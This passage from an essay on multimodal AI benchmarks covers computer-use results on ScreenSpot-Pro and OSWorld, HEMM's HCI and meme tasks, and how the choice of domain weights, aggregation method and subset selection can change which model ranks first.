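ScreenSpot-Pro tests the first of these steps. It has 1,581 instructions for 23 professional programs, including software for programming, engineering design and creative work. Each instruction describes a target on the screen, such as a button, and the model has to give its location. The targets cover less than 0.1% of the screen on average. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.1% is a square about 45 pixels wide. The target may also be one of dozens of similar icons.

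Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, scored 57.7% without tools, according to *Section 6*. Mythos 5 reached 87.3% in June 2026. Some of that rise may come from sharper images. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 screenshots of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, compared with 1,568 for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which scored 79.3%. With a tool for cropping the image, Mythos Preview scored 93.0%, slightly higher than Mythos 5 at 90.7%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in seeing small details, and a model that can zoom in depends less on high-resolution screenshots.

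OSWorld tests whether a model can complete whole tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing a document or managing files, using screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions. OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, has 361 tasks with up to 100 actions each. The blog Future Humanism reports that GPT-5.2 scored 47.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 75% a few months later, and people scored 72.4%. Mythos 5 scored 85.0% in June 2026.

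The human score is a rough guide, because it seems to date from the original 2024 version, before the benchmark's makers repaired faulty tasks. Scores also depend on how a company runs the test. After Anthropic fixed a bug in its zoom tool and let models write more per turn, it found that it had been underreporting Mythos Preview's score.

Longer tasks are still a problem. An agent that got 99% of its steps right and never corrected a mistake would complete 37% of tasks with 100 steps and fewer than 1% of tasks with 500. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks and allows up to 500 actions for each. Its partial score gives credit for every checkpoint the model reaches, while its strict pass rate counts only tasks with every checkpoint met. The table shows Anthropic's results from September 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

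| Model | Partial score | Strict pass rate | Average credit on tasks not fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% | 58% |

Fable 5.1 typically got more than halfway through the tasks it failed, which is impressive but may be of little use to someone who needed the whole task done. Safety filters stopped the two Fable models on some tasks, which then counted as zero, so their scores probably understate what the models can do without the filters.

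OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. These scores cannot safely be compared with Anthropic's, because the benchmark's makers have revised the tasks and Anthropic also corrected some of the set-up and marking.

By November, several companies' models had results on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. On the part that runs offline, Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at 89.3%, Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. These are again partial scores, so they don't show what share of the tasks each model completed.

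Developers have clearly put a lot of work into computer use. OpenAI presented it as a main strength of GPT-6 Astra and rebuilt parts of Codex, its coding agent, to make it faster at operating a computer. Anthropic's September review of its training data has a section on computer-use environments, in which a model practises such tasks. Screens suit this kind of training because new screenshots are easy to produce and a program can often check whether the model saved the right file or changed the right setting, whereas a diagnosis is harder to check.

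HCI was the weakest domain, and whether it is now one of the strongest depends on the comparison. Models are now strong on short computer tasks relative to people, and it would be wrong to cite HEMM as evidence that current models cannot understand screens. They might still lose marks on HEMM's own tasks, because some of the design topics in Enrico overlap.

The progress is also poor evidence that abilities learned on photographs carry over to screens, because developers trained their models on screens directly. It looks more like the progress of LLaVA, which closed a similar gap after training on the missing examples. Developers may have learned where to add data from a gap in HCI, which is a reasonable argument for having included HCI tasks in the benchmark, but a weaker one for keeping the same two tasks now that better ones exist.

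### Memes

Understanding a meme does not take specialist visual training, but it can require combining the image with the caption. For example, a photograph of an empty stadium might have the caption "Everyone who asked for your opinion". The stadium is easy to recognise, and the words alone are harmless. Together they are an insult, because the empty seats mean that nobody asked. If the stadium were full, the same caption would be a compliment.

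Hateful Memes, one of HEMM's datasets, uses changes of this kind. Its makers swapped the picture or the text in hateful memes to produce harmless ones, so that a model could not succeed by checking the words and the image separately. But the model only has to classify a meme as hateful or not, so it can still be right by guessing or for the wrong reason. It might label a meme hateful because it mentions a religion, without identifying whom the joke attacks.

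MemeCap, another of HEMM's datasets, is a more demanding test because a model must explain what the person who posted a meme meant. For the stadium meme, "an empty stadium with a caption about opinions" is accurate but misses the point. A good answer has to say that nobody wanted the other person's opinion. Such answers are hard to mark because the same point can be worded in many ways, and an answer that misses the joke may share more words with the reference than one that gets it. HEMM's measure, BARTScore, may not reliably distinguish the two.

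Understanding memes takes cultural knowledge that changes quickly. Many memes reuse a picture with an established meaning, such as a film still that stands for sarcasm, and someone who does not know that meaning will miss the joke. Models also learn new formats late. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1, so the model would not know a format that first spread the following October unless it could look it up. The memes in a fixed set may instead become too familiar, because explanations of them accumulate online and later models may have read them.

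People also disagree about which memes are hateful. If 60% of people consider a meme hateful, a panel of three people chosen at random will label it harmless by majority vote about 35% of the time. A model that agreed with most of the public would then lose a mark. Experts disagree about medical images too, but a biopsy or a later scan can sometimes settle the question. No such test can settle whether a joke about a group is hateful or only rude, especially if members of that group disagree.

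Refusals make scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model declines to answer questions about 30 of 100 memes and gets 63 of the other 70 right. Its accuracy is 63% if refusals count as mistakes and 90% if the benchmark leaves them out. Both figures are valid, but the first partly measures how cautious the model's developer is. HEMM avoided the choice by leaving out GPT-4V's results on two meme sets. A useful meme benchmark would report refusals separately, especially since newer models may refuse more or less often.

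HEMM's low scores on memes are now dated, but they are hard to explain if models struggle mainly with images that are rare on the web. Memes are common there, yet the models HEMM tested probably explained them about as badly as they answered questions about medical images. More training on pathology slides could plausibly fix the medical problem but would not help with memes. If a general benchmark should measure whether models understand what people mean by combining pictures and words, it also needs tasks like explaining memes, and good scores in health, science and HCI cannot substitute for them.

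## How the choice and weight of domains changes the ranking

Anyone who adds health tasks to a benchmark has to decide how much those tasks count towards the overall score. Using a plain average over datasets is also a choice of weights, because it gives the most weight to the domain with the most datasets.

Liang and colleagues' HEMM averages cover 28 datasets, 12 of them in multimedia. The table shows how much each domain counts when all datasets are weighted equally and when all domains are.

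| Domain | Average score | Datasets scored | Weight with equal datasets | Weight with equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimedia | 31.30 | 12 | 43% | 20% |
| Affect | 30.35 | 5 | 18% | 20% |
| Health | 20.24 | 4 | 14% | 20% |
| Science | 19.83 | 5 | 18% | 20% |
| HCI | 15.70 | 2 | 7% | 20% |
| Overall mean | | | 26.4 | 23.5 |

Neither mean is wrong. The first describes a typical dataset in HEMM and the second a typical domain.

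Giving each domain equal weight makes the result depend heavily on the smallest domain, HCI, even though it may seem fairer. Each HCI dataset then counts for 10% of the total and each multimedia dataset for 1.7%, so Enrico, with its overlapping answer options, would count as much as six multimedia datasets. If datasets vary equally within every domain, the two HCI datasets would also contribute about 40% of the variance due to the choice of datasets, compared with 7% if each dataset had equal weight.

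### When the weights decide the winner

Different weights can also change which model comes first, as invented scores for two models show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | 90 | 82 |
| Health | 50 | 60 |
| HCI | 55 | 62 |
| Overall, weighted 12:4:2 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Overall, equal weights | 65.0 | 68.0 |

The weights 12:4:2 are the numbers of multimedia, health and HCI datasets that HEMM scores. A wins with those weights, but B wins with equal weights. If health counts twice as much as HCI, A leads as long as everyday images have more than 53% of the weight. In a suite with four health and two HCI datasets, where each dataset gives the score shown for its domain, A wins if there are at least seven everyday-image datasets, and otherwise B wins. Adding one everyday-image dataset could therefore change the winner even if the models stay the same.

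Changing the domain weights can reverse the order of two models only if each is better than the other in at least one domain. Among the five invented models ranked earlier on photographs, slides and phone screens, seven of the ten pairs have one model that is better on all three, so no choice of weights can reverse their order.

A domain's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If every model scored between 60 and 61 on health, then even with half the total weight, health would contribute at most half a point to the gap between two models. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for systems that continue a story in words, pictures and speech, averages seven components equally. Removing one component moved none of the 32 systems more than two places in the ranking.

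Its other results show that the top system can change even when the overall ranking is stable. Across 18 ways of combining the components, the rank correlation with the original list never fell below 0.905, but one system rose from 15th to first when only the automatic measures counted. In *HandWorldBench* (2026), which tests models that simulate scenes centred on hands, the lowest correlation was 0.909 and the same model always came first. However, it only varied the weight of each of six categories between 1/12 and 1/4, a narrower range of choices than leaving out whole groups of measures. Both analyses weighted ways of scoring rather than domains.

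*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the choice of tasks. It compares 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial skills that robots need. Two of the benchmarks test pointing at a location, and another two, which test how objects relate in space, rank models almost identically. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair into one column, 22 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model made for such tasks, dropped nine. They do not present the merged ranking as the correct one, because deciding what to merge is also a choice.

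### Tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares combining several tasks into one ranking to an election, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. A "cardinal" benchmark, such as HEMM, averages the scores. An "ordinal" one uses only each task's ranking of the models, usually by counting how often one model beats another on the same task. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses an ordinal method, averaging models' ranks across tasks because the tasks' measures have incompatible scales.

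Ordinal methods avoid the problem of scale but have another. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting from 1950, implies that no ordinal method can always meet three reasonable conditions once there are at least three tasks and three models:

- No single task dictates the result.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

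Counting wins breaks the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, which could be four on photographs, three on slides and two on screens.

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| Four on photographs | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| Three on slides | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| Two on screens | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie with 10 wins each and R has 7. When S joins, no task changes its order of P, Q and R, but Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats it on only six. Q now has 19 wins and P has 16, so a model that nobody may want to use has broken the tie. (The paper's fraction for P implies 17 wins, but the rankings give 16. The order is the same.)

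HEMM's averages have a similar weakness, even though they use scores rather than ranks, because the worst model on each dataset sets the zero point. Suppose the reference answer has a raw score of −1 on two datasets, and the worst models score −6 and −4.5. Model X is 0.6 ahead of Y on the first, which becomes 12 points after scaling. Y is 0.5 ahead on the second, which becomes 14 points, so Y leads overall. If someone adds a very weak model that scores −6 on the second dataset, Y's lead there shrinks to 10 points and X moves ahead overall.

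### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt measure how much the tasks disagree and how easily the ranking changes. Their measure of disagreement, diversity, is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings show no overall agreement. With *n* tasks and no ties, it depends only on the average rank correlation ρ̄ between pairs of tasks:

diversity = (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − ρ̄).

For the five invented models, the correlations between photographs, slides and screens are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, which gives a diversity of 0.18. In the election example, the diversity is 0.96 before S joins.

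Sensitivity is the largest change in the ranking that "irrelevant" changes can cause, meaning changes that leave every task's own order of the models intact. For ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt add weaker models and check whether the top 20% change places. For cardinal ones, they replace some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays correct and a model would score *p* on random answers, its score *s* becomes

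α*s* + (1 − α)*p*.

Since *p* is the same for every model, the gaps between models shrink to α times their former size. This affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the task's weight by α. Suppose the questions for models A and B have four options, so *p* is 25, and someone randomises 60% of the answers in health and HCI. A's scores fall to 35 and 37, and B's fall to 39 and 39.8. B is still better in both domains, but with equal weights A now leads overall by 54.0 to 53.6.

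The two researchers looked for the most disruptive changes in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They report sensitivity as the share of model pairs that swap order and as the furthest any model moves as a fraction of the list's length.

| Cardinal benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that swap | Furthest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

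GLUE covers 87 models, so a model could move about 62 places even though the benchmark's tasks mostly agree. Diversity correlated with the two measures of sensitivity at 0.96 and 0.77 across the cardinal benchmarks, and at 0.61 and 0.50 across the ordinal ones. Zhang and Hardt also plotted two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores. If the correlations include these extremes, as the fitted lines do, they overstate how regular the pattern is among real benchmarks. No real benchmark did clearly better than a straight-line compromise between the two artificial ones.

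Some of this trade-off follows from the definitions. The cardinal test can keep 1% of a task's answers or fewer, which practically removes the task. If tasks rank models differently, removing some of them has to change the overall ranking. It is also debatable whether such a change is irrelevant, because people disagree about how much weight health should have.

Milder changes are more informative. When at least 10% of each task's answers stayed correct, the largest change in a model's rank was between 18% and 71% of the list, depending on the benchmark. Switching HEMM from equal weights for datasets to equal weights for domains changes relative weights by up to a factor of six, which is within the tenfold change that the 10% minimum allows. When at least half the answers stayed correct, one model on OpenLLM could still move by 45% of the list.

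However, OpenLLM is an extreme case. Its diversity of 0.82 over six tasks implies an average rank correlation of about 0.02 between tasks. The analysis covered only the top 100 models, and a model that reaches the top 100 despite a weak score on one task must be strong on others, so this selection lowers the correlations.

The ordinal results can also make changes in ranking seem larger than they are. On the seven image-generation benchmarks, the top 20% is about five models, so moving halfway through that group means moving two places. None of the 18 benchmarks tests models that answer questions about images, so the size of the effect in HEMM is unknown.

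The more that tasks from a specialist domain such as health change a ranking, the more the weight given to those tasks determines which model ranks first, and whoever builds the ranking has to justify that weight.

### Choosing a smaller set

A team that cannot run every dataset has to choose which to keep. In *Metritocracy* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues define what it means for a small set of measures to represent a larger one. Their first rule, positional representation, is meant to preserve models' good results in the smaller set. With a group size of 10, a model that comes first on 23 of 100 measures must come first on at least two of those kept, and one in the top two on 76 must be in the top two on at least seven.

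This rule allows a model to look better in the small set than in the full one. Positional proportionality prevents that as well. It requires that the share of measures on which a model reaches any given position differ by at most ε between the two sets. If ε is 4 percentage points and a model comes first on 20% of all measures, it must come first on 16% to 24% of those kept. Any method that awards points for positions will then give each model nearly the same average in both sets.

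Procaccia and colleagues prove that a set of (1/ε²) log(2*m*) measures is always enough for *m* models. For HEMM's 11 models and an ε of 10 points, that is about 309 measures, more than ten times HEMM's number of datasets. This guarantee covers the worst case, and far fewer measures can be enough for real data. In case studies of two suites of language tests and one set of hospital ratings, the team found sets of measures that were smaller than those in use and met the rules more closely.

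Designers can also require the small set to include datasets from certain groups, such as domains. For each group, they divide the number of datasets by a chosen group size, round down, and keep at least that many. For HEMM, a group size of four requires three datasets from multimedia, one each from affect, science and health, and none from HCI, which has only two. A group size of two requires six from multimedia and one from HCI.

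A small set chosen this way would reproduce HEMM's imbalance. Procaccia and colleagues warn about this, since their method assumes that the full set already reflects what its users want. They also advise repeating the selection from time to time, because a set that suits today's models may not suit later ones.

### Equal weights

A designer who uses equal weights still has to decide what to weight equally. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) gives images, audio and video the same weight and divides each share evenly among its tasks, so a modality with more tasks doesn't count for more. A model's final score is its average on the tasks it attempted, multiplied by the share of the benchmark it covered. A model that scores 80% on images and audio but cannot process video therefore gets 53% overall. HEMM gives image generation no weight by leaving it out of its averages.

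Giving domains equal weight does not prevent double counting, because two domains may overlap or one may contain near-copies of the same test. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) reduces the weight of benchmarks whose descriptions resemble many others. This worked when models had mostly been tested on the same benchmarks. When companies reported different ones, a model could have results for only part of a group of similar benchmarks, and that group then counted too little for that model. The paper addresses this by calculating the weights separately for each model.

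### Weights from actual use

Another option is to weight domains by how often people use them, which would give health a large weight. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of US volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health and medicine was the main subject of 10.2%, the largest share of 28 subjects and ahead of work and making images. A broader count that includes emotional support gives 22%, so changing only the definition of health could double its weight.

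Other sources agree that health questions are common. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that health care accounts for over 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. That share is lower than the US figure for conversations, but it counts messages instead.

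Images also make up a growing share of ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia accounted for 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports an earlier rise from 2% to just over 7% within a year. OpenAI's category includes making and finding images as well as analysing them, so its figure does not show how often people ask questions about a photograph.

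Computer use is harder to count. Coding help is only 4.6% of requests in OpenAI's October figures, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and warns that technical uses are probably underrepresented. Much computer use probably happens in the excluded products, so the data can't show whether HCI tasks are common.

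Health is a common use of AI, but the kinds of images in HEMM's health datasets may be rare in practice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) mentions people trying to diagnose themselves and understand lab results. They can type those questions or photograph a printout, but few patients have a pathology slide to upload. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users in the US have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health to ChatGPT since July 2026. Much of that information is text and numbers.

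The share of health conversations that include an image is missing, and it could determine the ranking. As a rough illustration, if everyday images have a weight of 7.8 and health has 10.2, with HCI ignored, B beats A by 69.5 to 67.3. If only one health conversation in ten includes an image, the weight for health drops to 1.02 and A wins by 85.4 to 79.5. The real calculation would be messier, because the 7.8 and 10.2 come from different groups of people and one counts messages while the other counts conversations.

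### Weights from the cost of errors

Frequency ignores how much harm a mistake does. A wrong answer about a holiday photograph rarely matters, while a wrong answer about a mole might delay treatment. If domain *d* accounts for a share *f* of requests, an error there costs *c* and the model is right with probability *s*, the expected cost per request is

Σ *f*(1 − *s*)*c*, summed over all domains.

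Suppose 90 of 100 requests concern everyday images, 8 concern health and 2 concern screens. If the invented scores are percentages of correct answers, A makes about 14 mistakes and B about 20. If a health error counts 20 times as much as any other, A's weighted error total is 90 and B's is 81, so B is the better choice despite making more mistakes. The two tie when a health error counts about nine times as much.

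People will disagree about whether the right number is 5 or 50, but they can see what they disagree about. A single penalty per domain is still crude. In health, it would count missing a cancer the same as misnaming a harmless rash, and an answer of "I don't know" may do much less harm than either.

### No weights

Benchmark designers can also publish each model's score in each domain and let readers choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) calls this set of scores an evaluation profile and points to leaderboards that let users change the weights and recalculate the ranking. If one model is better than another in every domain, no weights are needed to rank the two.

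Showing the lowest domain score next to the average is a useful compromise, because a high average can hide a serious weakness. Health is the lowest domain for both A and B, at 50 and 60. The health questions may be harder, so each figure is best compared with other models' health scores. Ranking models by their lowest score alone would give one small or badly marked domain too much control over the result. In HEMM that domain would often be HCI, which has two datasets. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, compared several rules. Equal weights gave a rank correlation of 0.967 with the official list and swapped only the top two systems, while a rule that let the weakest component limit the score gave a correlation of 0.755.

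### Which weights suit which purpose

A developer tracking progress needs to use the same weights from one version to the next. The exact weights matter less, as long as the developer also checks each domain separately. Otherwise an easy gain of five points on photographs could hide a loss of three on slides. Win counts are unsuitable because a model's result can change when someone adds a competitor. HEMM's scaling is also unsuitable unless the developer fixes the zero points.

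A buyer with one use should ignore the overall average. A clinic that wants help with skin photographs should give that task all the weight and run enough of its own cases to tell the leading models apart. Other domains matter only if staff will also use the model for other work. B's ten-point lead in health would be a reason to test B first, but that lead is an average over slides and X-rays and may not hold for skin photographs.

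An evaluator judging breadth has the most reason to weight domains equally, because the aim is to see whether ability extends across them. Equal weighting works only if each domain has enough datasets, and two are not enough for HCI. The evaluator should publish the score for each domain, highlight the lowest-scoring one and recalculate the ranking under several plausible sets of weights. If model A leads under some and model B under others, reporting that they have different strengths is more accurate than naming a winner.
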